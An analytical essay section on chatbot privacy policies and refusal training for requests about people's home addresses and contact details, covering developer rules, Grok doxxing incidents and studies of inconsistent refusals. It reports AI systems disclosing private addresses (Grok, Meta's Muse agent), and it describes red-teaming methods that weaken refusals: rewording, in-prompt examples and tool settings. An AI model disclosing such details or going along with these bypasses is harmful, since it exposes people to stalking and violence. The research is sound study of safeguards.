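Anthropic has published much shorter principles. Its *Notice On Model Training* (2024), since replaced, quotes two that the company used in training Claude. Under one, the model should choose the response that is "most respectful of everyone's privacy". Under the other, it should choose the response with the least personal, private or confidential information about others. Neither describes a particular kind of request. Under the second principle alone, refusing the Toronto user would be the better answer, because a refusal contains no phone number. Anthropic also says it trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training text, even if a user prompts it to. This covers details Claude has memorised, but not those on pages that a search tool has just found.

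Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the company's current statement of how its models should think and act, corrects for this bias towards refusal by saying that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be helpful in a "refuse-if-in-doubt way". The company generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, and leaves some subjects, such as medical advice and cybersecurity, to separate guidelines. It admits that rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to spot, and a model harder to manipulate. Anthropic therefore thinks rules make most sense when mistakes would be severe, when a model's judgement may be unreliable, or when flexibility would reward people for manipulating it.

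Requests for home addresses meet at least two of those conditions, because a mistake can get someone killed and a stalker has good reason to lie about why they want the address. By Anthropic's own reasoning, there is a strong case for a firm rule against giving out private people's addresses. Judgement is more useful for borderline details, such as the work phone number of an Acme employee.

The best evidence of Google's policy is how Gemini behaves. In Harrison Dupré's test, Gemini, like ChatGPT and Claude, refused simple requests for addresses, citing privacy. A month later it refused to give Sherman an address but named websites that sell them. If that reflects Google's policy, the company distinguishes between giving out an address and telling someone where to find one.

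xAI's documents were the weakest. In December 2025, according to Harrison Dupré, xAI stated in Grok's model card (a document describing an AI system and its safeguards) that filters should reject certain classes of harmful requests. It didn't specifically list requests for personal information among them, or the use of Grok for stalking. In its terms of service, however, xAI banned users from violating anyone's privacy.

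The terms of service are a contract between xAI and its users, and they put the responsibility on the person asking. A user who looked up an ex-partner's address might have broken the contract, but nothing in the model card required Grok to refuse. The person whose address Grok gave out isn't a party to the contract and would rarely know about the breach. Grok's behaviour matched the documents, as Harrison Dupré received only one flat refusal in her test. xAI did not respond to her request for comment.

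### Is repeating a public record doxxing?

The most contested part of OpenAI's rule is that it covers information already online. Harrison Dupré mentions the main argument against this, that Grok only sifts through information that is on the web anyway, in databases that generally don't violate US federal privacy law.

This argument is stronger than it may sound. Few people objected when telephone directories printed home addresses. If a chatbot refuses to give an address that is already online, a stalker can get it from a data broker, while someone trying to return a lost wallet may give up. The refusal also leaves the broker's page online, so it may protect the developer's reputation more than the person who lives at the address.

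Critics reply that a chatbot makes the information easier to get, combines it and can spread it further. Harrison Dupré found that broker sites are often crowded and confusing, whereas Grok could search them efficiently and check the results against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. A phone book covered one area, people could ask to be left out of it, and it didn't show which of four people with the same name worked at the local clinic. Only people who opened the book saw an address in it, whereas Grok can post one publicly on X, the social network where many people use the chatbot.

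Parts of this reply don't apply to every case. When Grok copied an address from a single broker's page, it wasn't aggregating anything, and an answer in a private chat reaches only one person. The remaining concern is that chatbots make personal information easier to find. But search engines also made public records much easier to find, and if ease is the problem, data brokers contribute more to it than chatbots do. That is a good reason to regulate brokers, but a chatbot's developer should still act, because it controls its own product and can't close down a broker.

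OpenAI accepts a version of the public-records argument when it lets a model reformat the school directory. It is right to treat this differently from a request to find someone's address from their name, because the user with the directory already has the phone numbers. The flaw in the public-records argument is that information can be online somewhere without being available to the person asking. A clinic's number on its own home page is available to everyone, so refusing to repeat it protects nobody. But the critics have the better argument about private people's home addresses, because finding a tenant's address may take an evening and some money, and a chatbot that supplies it in seconds makes a real difference.

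### How public is a public figure?

Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, describes a case that tests the rule for public figures. In late November 2025, the founder of an American sports media company posted a photo on X of his front lawn, which someone had vandalised during his feud with a football coach. The photo showed an unusual mailbox but no address. A user who liked the mailbox asked Grok where it was, and Grok replied with a street address. By the time Wilkins wrote about it, the reply had more than 1.3 million views and was still online. The lawn at that address looked the same on Google Street View, though Wilkins says the address could be wrong.

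OpenAI's rule doesn't bind xAI, but Grok's answer would clearly break it. The rule allows a model to share information about a public figure only if the information is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. The address partly meets the first condition, since a newspaper had already reported the purchase of the house and the town it was in. It clearly fails the second, because someone had just vandalised the lawn and Grok told a huge audience where the house was. Fame made the address easier to find and more dangerous to reveal. If Grok had the wrong house, it exposed a household that had nothing to do with the feud.

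Posting a picture of his lawn does not mean the founder consented to having his address published, even though he has built a career on provoking people. Wilkins sees some irony in the case, because reporters who covered the founder or his company have faced harassment and sometimes doxxing, but doesn't think anyone deserves it. Grok could have answered only that the mailbox was outside the founder's home.

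A model should nearly always refuse to give out a person's home address, even if that person is a public figure. Official residences are an exception, since it makes no sense to withhold an address as widely known as the British prime minister's. Whether someone is a public figure matters more for other details. A model should often provide a politician's age, salary or court record, even though it would withhold the same facts about a private person.

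It is less clear who counts as a public figure. Suppose a bus driver appears in a popular video of a dog rescue. For a week, millions of people know his face, and news sites report his employer and usual route. Those facts are generally public, but repeating them could help a stranger find him at work, so testing for likely harm protects him better than deciding whether he is famous. In the 2024 notice, Anthropic described its rules as protecting privacy "particularly of non-public figures", which suggests that the difference between public and non-public figures is one of degree.

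### Cases the rules leave unclear

The OpenAI rule doesn't specify whether old addresses count as private. In Harrison Dupré's test, seven of Grok's answers gave addresses that had once been correct but were out of date. A novelist's lodgings in 1920 are literary history, but an address that someone left last year can lead a stranger to the new occupants, or to relatives who still live there. The safest reading is that a living person's recent former address is private.

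Sole traders who work from home fall between the estate agents and the people whose home addresses the model should protect. A piano tuner who works in her front room might give only a phone number and the name of her town on her website, while a business register lists her full address because the law requires it. A model should give the number, which she publishes for customers, but should probably withhold the address, since she chose not to advertise it. If she invites customers to bring their instruments to the house, she has made the address part of her business, and refusing to share it would only lose her customers.

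People who search for themselves have the strongest case for an answer, because giving them their own details doesn't violate anyone's privacy. But a chatbot usually can't confirm who is typing, so if it made an exception for people searching for themselves, anyone looking for Ilse Corrant could claim to be her. The model can still explain how to find and remove broker listings, though that means naming the brokers, which Sherman opposes.

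Process servers, who deliver court papers, often need a current home address for a plainly legitimate reason. OpenAI's rule has no exception for good causes, so the model must refuse. This seems acceptable, because process servers have other ways to find people and can usually afford them, and because anyone can claim to be a process server. Journalists are a harder case. They may need to reach someone quickly to offer a chance to reply before publishing an accusation, which benefits that person too. A work email address or a lawyer's number will often be enough, and a model should help find those. Sometimes a journalist can only reach the person by going to their home, and then the rule slows honest reporting.

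The hardest case is a request from a woman who wants to know whether an abusive former partner has moved nearby. Her safety may depend on the answer. But her abuser could send the same request about her, with the same story, and no model can reliably tell from the text which of them sent it. OpenAI also wants people to have easy access to safety-critical information, so its principles support both answering and refusing. I don't expect better judgement to solve this, because the missing information is the sender's identity.

 

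Refusing both the victim and the abuser is a less dangerous mistake than answering both. A victim who doesn't get the address she asks for can still go to the police, a court or a domestic violence service, and the model should tell her how to reach them. If the abuser gets her address, she may have to move again.

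## How refusal is trained, and what the model learns from it

A developer's privacy rule has no effect on a chatbot until training changes how the model answers. Developers publish little about how they train for privacy, but OpenAI has described its general method. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the version used for GPT-5, in which privacy is one of several categories of request.

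### From a written rule to a trained model

OpenAI writes a specification for each category, including privacy, that sets out which answers are safe. Developers also need example requests for training, which they can write by hand, generate with a model or take from users' conversations. OpenAI has used all three sources for its tests.

A training example might begin with a direct request for the home address of Pell Varrow, the invented man from Sorrel Street. OpenAI gives the request and the privacy specification to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and tells the model to consult the specification. The model might write that Varrow is a private individual and that the rule covers home addresses, and then decline. Another model, which also has the specification, judges the answers and discards any example whose answer breaks the rule.

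OpenAI then deletes the specification from the input and fine-tunes the model on the request, reasoning and refusal that remain. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of chosen examples. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the request alone makes that reasoning and refusal more likely. The model learns to apply the rule without the specification in its input.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, a grader (usually another model) scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns depends heavily on the grader. If the grader passes answers that give Varrow's street without the house number, the model will learn to give out street names.

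Developers also add safeguards outside the model. A blocklist is a fixed list of items, such as websites, names or search terms, that the surrounding software blocks. Like excluding broker sites from search, it works however the user words the request, but blocking a name affects everyone who has it. Blocking "Nora Tellwright" to protect the clinic employee would also hide a mayoral candidate with the same name. Developers can also monitor accounts for abuse, which may stop a persistent stalker, but usually only after the first few answers.

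### Where the model draws the line

A grader has to weigh disclosures against over-refusals. Let V be the reward for a helpful answer to a legitimate request, D the penalty for disclosing a protected detail, and R the penalty for an over-refusal. Let p be the chance, as far as the model can tell from the request, that answering would disclose something protected. The expected reward for answering is

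(1 − p)V − pD

and the expected reward for declining is

−(1 − p)R

Declining therefore pays when p is greater than

(V + R) / (V + R + D)

Because answers on the wrong side of the line lose reward on average, training pushes a model towards behaving as if it did this sum, though no model literally does it.

Suppose V and R are both 1 and D is 8, which puts the line at 2/10, or 20%. Of 100 requests for the phone numbers of people who work from home, such as piano tuners, suppose 85 answers would give a business number and 15 a private one. Answering all of them scores 85 − 120, or −35, and declining all of them scores −85, so the model learns to answer and gives out 15 people's private numbers.

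If the developer raises D to 38, the line drops to 5%. Answering now scores 85 − 570, or −485, while declining still scores −85, so the model learns to decline. Declining protects the 15 people but turns away 85 users with an ordinary question. If the developer then raises R from 1 to 9, the line moves back to about 21% and the model learns to answer again.

A developer can also make a model refuse more readily for some users than for others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the model's tests and safeguards, describes training the model so that OpenAI can make its refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI connects this to requests that could serve good or bad ends, and doesn't specifically mention personal information.

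Changing the penalties doesn't make p more accurate. Suppose someone words a request for Varrow's address so innocently that the model treats it as having a 3% chance of disclosing anything. With V and R at 1, D would have to be about 65 before the model declined. At that setting, the model would also decline every other request above 3%, which could easily include the request for Plano estate agents' numbers that OpenAI wants it to answer.

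### Teaching a model to refuse by name

*Learning to Refuse* (2024) shows how hard this balance is to strike. Liu, Zhu and colleagues wanted a model to stop answering questions about people who exercise their right to erasure, without retraining it from scratch. They took 2,492 people from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. Then they tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and kept the 466 people about whom it answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. They chose about a tenth of these people to protect, and the model was supposed to keep answering questions about the rest.

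Earlier researchers had trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about protected people. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the model also stopped answering many questions about other people. They suspected that such a vague reply doesn't teach a model whom to protect, so they used refusals based on 100 templates that included the person's name.

They also made extra examples by replacing the name in a question with another person's. For instance, a question about somebody else's nationality might become one about Ilse Corrant's. The researchers would pair it with a refusal if she were on the protected list, and otherwise with whatever the original model said about her nationality. The model saw the same question with different names and different correct responses.

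Liu and colleagues tested the model on questions kept out of training. In the version with the best overall score, accuracy fell by 94% for the protected people and by 32% for everyone else. Under the same conditions, the "I don't know" method cut accuracy by 96% and 48%. Another version of the new method cut accuracy for everyone else by only 24%, but it protected people less well, with a drop of 81%. The best-scoring version kept most of its general ability, as its average on five standard language tests fell only from 62.5% to 60.8%.

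All these versions were also trained to keep answering questions about unprotected people. Without that training, the model gave almost no correct answers about anyone. In the notation above, V and R were zero, so the line was at zero and declining was always the best choice.

The damage was also worse when there were fewer people to protect. When the protected list covered 1% of people instead of 10%, accuracy for everyone else fell to 28% of its original level. Liu and colleagues explain that they used only as many reminders as protected examples, so a shorter list meant fewer reminders. More reminders might solve this, but the result is still a concern because a company that has just received its first few erasure requests would also have a short list.

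Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects everything about a person, including harmless facts. Refusing to give a politician's nationality would be a mistake under OpenAI's current rule. The people in the experiment were mostly well known, so their Wikipedia facts needed little protection. The test checked only whether the model gave the right answer, so it couldn't show whether the model had lost the fact or had just learned to respond to the name with a refusal. The second is much more likely, because the training consisted of names and refusals.

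A list of names also doesn't protect people who don't know they need to be on it. OpenAI instead trains its models to refuse certain types of request. It says it has long trained them to refuse requests for private information, "such as a private person's home address". This should protect even people the developer has never heard of.

### What OpenAI's scores show

That statement comes from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which also contains OpenAI's most informative test of its privacy safeguards. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that reads many websites and writes a report with citations. OpenAI recognised that this made aggregation easier. Before launching the feature in February 2025, it revised its policies on personal data, made new training examples and tests, and added a blocklist. It then compared the launched model with a version it calls "rails free".

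| Test set | Launched model | "Rails free" version |
|---|---|---|
| 55 examples written by hand | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 200 synthetic examples | 0.98 | 0.78 |

A perfect score is 1. If each example counted as either a pass or a fail, the launched model failed about two of the hand-written examples and the rails-free version failed 17. On the synthetic examples, the launched model failed four and the rails-free version failed 44. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance, so the safeguards that separate the two versions helped on these examples.

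OpenAI doesn't define "rails free" in its account of the test, so it is much harder to tell which safeguards those were. If the phrase means the trained model with the blocklist switched off, then training alone left 17 failures and the blocklist prevented 15 of them. If it means a model with neither the blocklist nor the new privacy training, the scores don't show how much each contributed. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI uses "pre-mitigation" for a model without the additional safety training, so "rails free" may well mean something else. The difference matters because the model keeps its training when it is used in other products, which may not include the blocklist.

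OpenAI also doesn't describe what was on the blocklist, how it scored the answers, or whether over-refusals counted as failures. If the test included legitimate requests, a model with no privacy protection could have passed those by answering them, and the 0.69 score would overstate how well deep research protects personal information. The card includes a general measure of over-refusal, on which deep research scored 0.86 and the older GPT-4o 0.71, but this covers disallowed content as a whole.

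OpenAI's later *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports scores on a different set of tests, for a product that can operate a web browser for its user. Under OpenAI's policy, the agent should not search online to find or infer personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. In testing, the agent refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks. OpenAI also blocked it from some websites associated with activities that its usage policies prohibit, but people-search sites may not be among them because they operate legally in the US.

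On OpenAI's standard test questions, the agent scored 0.996 and 0.988 in two categories of personal data. By then OpenAI's models did so well on these questions that the scores no longer distinguished between them, so the company had built a harder set from realistic conversations, many with several rounds of questions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, also reports results on the harder kind of test.

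| Card | Model | Personal-data score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o3 | 0.925 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 0.932 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 1.000 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.000 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.931 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.966 |

For the test, OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The July and December scores can't safely be compared, because OpenAI may have changed the test in between.

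The December figures may also rest on very few examples. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations in its table, but 0.931 and 0.966 match 27 and 28 passes out of 29, though multiples of 29 and some much larger numbers would also fit. If there were only 29, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed only one more conversation than its predecessor, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10% on conversations like these.

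The scores in this table measure only whether the model avoided a disallowed answer. A model that refused to give the Toronto mayor's office number would pass, and a model that refused everything would score 1.000. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra is better in this respect because OpenAI reports over-refusals as well as unsafe answers, and it found that Astra improved on both.

By then, OpenAI had dropped personal data from several of its published tables. The tables of disallowed content in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) include scores for harassment, self-harm and other subjects, but none for personal data. Personal data is also missing from the tables for GPT-5.5 in April, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July, and in the August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026). In a note to the July table, OpenAI says it merged two other categories and renamed a third, but doesn't mention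 personal data. Near-perfect scores can't be the whole reason for the omission, because OpenAI kept the extremism category even though several models had also scored 1.000 on it. OpenAI may still run the privacy test internally.

### Scoring the whole answer

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI consider refusal training brittle because it teaches a model when to refuse rather than what an unsafe answer contains. For example, OpenAI's o3 refused a question about igniting fireworks but fully answered one that asked for the same information in more technical language. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals to answers that explain the refusal or offer a safer alternative.

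Having a model reason over a written policy doesn't solve this problem on its own. OpenAI calls this technique deliberative alignment and used it for o1 and o3 before GPT-5. Those models learned to consult the policy, but they still had to either comply or refuse. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced safe-completions, which keeps the reasoning and adds a third option. The model can answer in full, give only the part of an answer that the policy allows, or decline and suggest something else.

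The grading also changed. During reinforcement learning, one score from 0 to 1 measures how well the answer follows the policy, and another measures how helpful it is. A useful alternative counts as helpful even if the model declines the original request. The reward is the product of the two scores. The invented scores below show how that might work for a request for Varrow's address.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
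|---|---|---|---|
| His full address | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| His street, without the number | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A refusal with an offer to draft a letter that a mutual friend could pass on | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model learns to offer the letter, which is the best answer here. But if the grader treated a street name as almost harmless and scored it 0.8 for safety, an answer that gave the street would earn 0.64 and beat the letter. A street name is most of what a person needs to find the home of someone like Nora Tellwright.

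Multiplying the scores also limits the penalty for a disclosure. In the earlier notation, a developer could make D as large as it liked, but in the published formula giving out an address scores 0, which is no worse than a completely useless answer. If a full answer would score 1 when it is safe and the letter always scores 0.6, the full answer has the higher expected score until the chance of a disclosure reaches 40%. OpenAI may offset this elsewhere in training, but the formula doesn't reflect how much worse it is to expose someone than to waste a user's time.

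Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, including some about private data. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and was about as safe as the refusal-trained model when the intent was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. It was also more helpful, especially on malicious requests, where its safe answers scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale. Some of that gain arises because flat refusals get the lowest score.

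The evidence that safe-completions protect personal information is thinner than the headline results suggest. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in every category, including sensitive information, but the two released models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models, but they saw only requests about illicit behaviour. More than half of the 9,000 prompts were about illicit behaviour too, and the largest safety gains in the controlled comparison were for illicit requests and hate speech.

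When safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. Among unsafe answers to biology questions, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The reduction in harm is probably smaller for addresses, because a stranger can use an address immediately, whereas someone given a vague description of a laboratory procedure would still have to work out much of it.

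Rewarding helpful alternatives creates another problem. For someone who wants a private person's address, the most helpful alternative is an explanation of where to find it, such as the list of data brokers that ChatGPT gave Sherman. A grader could easily score that answer as helpful, and also as safe because it contains nobody's address.

On personal data, the Thinking versions of OpenAI's models, which reason at length before answering, scored lower in December 2025 than the Instant versions, which are built for quick replies. This doesn't support OpenAI's claim that reasoning helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to get round them. On requests for illicit help, GPT-5.2 Thinking did much better than GPT-5.2 Instant, with 0.953 against 0.827. The versions differ in other ways, and one or two conversations could account for the gap on personal data, so these scores don't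 prove that reasoning makes a model worse at protecting privacy. But developers shouldn't assume that an improvement on illicit requests will carry over to personal data.

### Protecting the information itself

Safe-completion training grades answers, but it still depends on recognising the request. In Yuan and colleagues' method, each prompt belongs to a safety category, and the grader checks the answer against the specification for that category. A request for Varrow's address counts as a privacy request, so the grader looks for disclosures. If a user asks for a history of Sorrel Street and the answer mentions that Varrow lives at number 14, the grader may not apply the privacy specification, because a question about local history would not be categorised as a privacy request.

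Even with the right specification, the grader may not recognise a disclosure. It scores an answer using only the prompt and the final response, so the Spanish engineer's number would be indistinguishable from a pharmacy's.

The parts of OpenAI's system that act on the information itself are mostly outside this training. The company filters its training data to reduce the personal information in it, and a blocklist can keep some pages or names out of an answer. Output checks can catch what remains, but OpenAI doesn't list any among its privacy safeguards for deep research, though it lists output classifiers and filters for other disallowed content in that product. By July 2026, OpenAI had added classifiers that can stop GPT-5.6 partway through an unsafe answer, in a system designed around cybersecurity and biological threats.

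Refusal training can therefore work as designed and still leave Varrow's address exposed. It rewards the model for declining requests that resemble those in its privacy examples. To protect his address, the model would also have to leave it out when someone asks for a delivery route, a summary of a planning dispute or a list of people who signed a petition. Training only on requests for addresses does little to teach the model to do this.

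## Why one wording is refused and another answered

A model learns in training how closely a request must resemble the training examples before it refuses, and the developer doesn't specify this. The model can end up relying on things unrelated to privacy, such as the length of a message or whether it can send emails. Two requests for Pell Varrow's address can therefore get different answers.

### How a request becomes a refusal

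As a model reads a request, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce its answer. To find refusal in these numbers, researchers average the activations for requests the model refused and subtract the average for requests it answered. The result is a direction, and the further a new request's activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to refuse. According to the research review in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the activations along one such direction substantially changes whether a model refuses. Later researchers found that refusal involves several directions.

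Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the refused requests average (3, 1) and the answered ones average (0, −3). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A plain request for Varrow's address produces the activations (2, 1), so it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 2. The same request in the middle of a long message about a school reunion produces (1, −0.5) and scores 0.2. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer would contain Varrow's address. If the model tends to refuse anything above 1, it will refuse the plain request and answer the one about the reunion.

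Rodríguez and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The refusal direction mostly reflects surface signals rather than the model's representation of harmfulness. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, looked for surface signals of inconsistent treatment in 876 harmful requests put to small open models. The models treated requests with obviously alarming words, such as "bomb", slightly more consistently than others, and requests of several sentences slightly less consistently. Larsen then trained a simple classifier on features such as word count and average word length. Given one request that got inconsistent results and one that didn't, it would pick the inconsistent one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest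 success, but word length doesn't indicate who might get hurt. The results are also worrying for address requests, which need no alarming words.

### Rewording

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) took requests that two of OpenAI's GPT-4-series models refused and made small changes to the wording that kept the meaning the same. Over more than 3,200 runs, both models refused more than 94% of the time. But about a third of the original requests had at least one altered version that got past a refusal, and testing only the original wordings would have missed all of these failures.

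Requests for text, such as ransom notes, succeeded much more often than requests for working malware, which never succeeded. An address is also text, and asking for one looks more like an everyday question than asking for malware does. The comparison is loose, though, because the model composes a ransom note, while an address is a fact about somebody.

A model can also refuse often without refusing consistently. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) used about 10,000 prompts in clusters of paraphrases and compared each refused prompt with close paraphrases that the same model had answered. Some models with similar refusal rates differed greatly in consistency. Llama models had often answered a near-copy of a prompt they refused. Qwen models were the most consistent, and GPT models fell in between.

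### Examples in the prompt

A user can put example questions and answers into a message before asking the real question. Language models continue patterns, so if every example question is answered, the model is more likely to answer the real one too. Yang, Huang and Sang (2024) measured how well refusal held up against this in *Exploring the Privacy Protection Capabilities of Chinese Large Language Models*. They collected 500 public records about scholars and asked four chat models for personal details such as email addresses, first with no examples and then with three.

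| Model | Refusals with no examples | Refusals with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 98.9% | 55.7% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 100% | 15.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 98.7% | 7.1% |
| InternLM-7B | 68.9% | 1.4% |

Baichuan2 went from refusing every question to refusing fewer than one in six. With three examples, 498 of its answers contained something in the form of an email address, but only 16 of those addresses were exactly right. The four models together got 33 right. Nearly all of these combined a scholar's name with a workplace, both supplied in the prompt, so Yang and colleagues did not count them as memorised. The models had little to disclose once they stopped refusing, but a chatbot that can search the web would have had more.

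These percentages come from small models that are now out of date. Qwen alone has since gone through several generations. Current models still follow patterns in their input, so a developer can't assume the problem has gone away until somebody repeats the test on them.

### Personas and languages

Whether a model refuses can also depend on who appears to be speaking. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models tasks such as rating how offensive a text was, under 15 personas, including a Christian and a transgender woman. The tasks were harmless, so any refusal was a mistake. On the offensiveness task, the models refused 14.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0% to 87%. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused about 13% of the time with a persona and almost never without one.

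Whether a model refused depended more on the model and task than on the persona. Newer Llama and Qwen models hardly ever refused, which led Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues to conclude that earlier research had overestimated the effect of personas. The second generation of Gemma, however, refused more than the first. Refusal rates still varied by persona, averaging 14.7% across models and tasks for the Black persona and 4.2% for the able-bodied one.

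This evidence bears only indirectly on doxxing. The study measured wrongful refusals, not wrongful disclosures. Its prompts also assigned a persona to the model, whereas someone looking for an address is more likely to describe themselves, for example as a worried sister or a police officer.

The identity of the person in the request can also affect whether a chatbot refuses. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini with requests to alter photographs of people. Requests containing the word "gay" drew more refusals than those containing "straight", and requests involving Asian and Hispanic identities drew more than those involving Black or White ones. If requests for addresses follow a similar pattern, a person's name could affect how well a chatbot protects their address. An evaluator could check this by sending the same request many times and changing only the name.

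There is less evidence about how language affects refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that refusal directions transfer from one language to another. A model that learned to refuse mainly in English therefore probably carries some of that behavior over to Spanish. It could still refuse less often in Spanish, because the two languages can share a direction but have different cut-offs for refusal. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues name language as a plausible source of variation, but they tested only in English to keep the study manageable.

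### Tools

The best evidence that the setting matters comes from Rodríguez and colleagues' own experiments. They gave eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, harmful tasks from a public test called AgentHarm. They kept each task's description the same but changed its setting. In the conversational version, the model had no tools and had to answer in prose. In the tool version, the model was shown software functions for carrying out the task, and the prompt told it to use them.

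The eight models refused 72.5% to 99.8% of the tasks in conversation, but 9.6% to 79.4% with tools. Every model refused less with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Just showing the models the tools caused part of this drop. When the prompt included the functions but asked for a written answer and gave no instruction to use them, refusals fell by 6.4 to 38.9 points. A chatbot with web search is always shown at least one tool, although the tools in this experiment included some made for the harmful task itself.

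To find out why, Rodríguez and colleagues built a harm direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Scores along this direction still separated the two kinds fairly well when tools were present, so the models still represented the difference. But they refused only at a higher score. In the earlier arithmetic, the plain request for Varrow's address would still score 2, but the cut-off would have moved from 1 to 3. Refusal rates with and without tools differed most, by 43 to 98 percentage points, for the third of harmful tasks with the lowest harm scores. A polite request for an address probably belongs among these milder tasks.

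They also ran a smaller test on private information, with 250 scenarios adapted from the PrivacyLens dataset. In each, the model acted for a user and had access to a private detail about somebody else. Its instructions told it not to disclose such details to anyone unauthorised. The user then asked it to send the detail to an unauthorised person.

| Model | Refusals in conversation | Refusals with a tool |
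|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.4% | 22.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 67.6% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 56.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34.0% | 29.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B refused 249 of the 250 requests in conversation but only one with a tool. An evaluator who tested it only in conversation would have thought it the safest of the eight models. Gemma-4-31B changed much less and refused more often with a tool than any other model, but it still failed to refuse 29% of the requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused only about a third of the requests in either setting, and the small difference between the two could be due to chance.

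The harm score again separated the private requests from harmless ones, this time almost perfectly. That result is weaker than it looks, because the harmless requests said the message would contain nothing private, and the score may partly reflect that phrase. In the main experiment, the researchers counted any call to the relevant tool as compliance but had another model judge the written answers. If they did the same here, a model that sent an email but left out the secret would have counted as a failure. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that such differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could, so leading commercial models, which often reason before they act, may do better.

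Even so, counting alone is unlikely to explain a 99-point difference. The difference also fits the Muse case, in which Meta's agent messaged a seller's home address to a buyer. Nobody has shown that Muse failed for the same reason, but an agent arranging a sale is in the kind of setting where these models refused least. Research on deliberately defeating safeguards also finds that refusals are easier to break when tools are involved.

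The setting also includes the software around the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a refusal can happen: a classifier can stop the request, the model can write a refusal, or a filter can remove the finished answer. On one set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals therefore came from the classifier. Two products built on the same model could treat identical wording differently if only one had that classifier.

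### The same request twice

A model can also refuse a request one time and answer it the next, even when nothing has changed. It usually picks each fragment of text at random, favoring likelier ones. If it gives a 95% chance to words that open a refusal and 5% to words that open an answer, about one reply in twenty will start as an answer, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from its start. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely fragments. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the likeliest.

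Larsen ran each of the 876 harmful requests 20 times on each of four models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Responses were classed as refusals, partial answers or full answers, and between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one kind. Some of those changes were only from a refusal to a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of inconsistent requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The model that graded the responses was also slightly inconsistent, and sometimes gave different labels to identical texts.

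Most requests got the same result every time. On Llama 3.1 8B, results varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and the least for requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that results vary most where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. If that holds for personal information, a model should respond more consistently to requests for a private person's home address than to requests for the phone number of a piano tuner who works from home.

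Larger commercial models vary too. *Physiognomy Revisited* found that GPT sometimes refused and sometimes carried out the same request to alter a photograph. Gemini refused less often, but its results were more consistent. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* started with 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, and found between 9 and 144 per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The search began with only one reply to each prompt, so it may have missed others, but these models seem to consistently refuse or consistently answer most of the prompts.

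Consistency also depends on whether a prompt is reworded or run again. Qwen models were the most consistent across paraphrases, but across repeated runs two of them were the least consistent of the four models Larsen tested. The studies used different prompts and measures, so these results don't conflict. A developer who has made refusals consistent in one respect still has to check the others.

### Secondary requests

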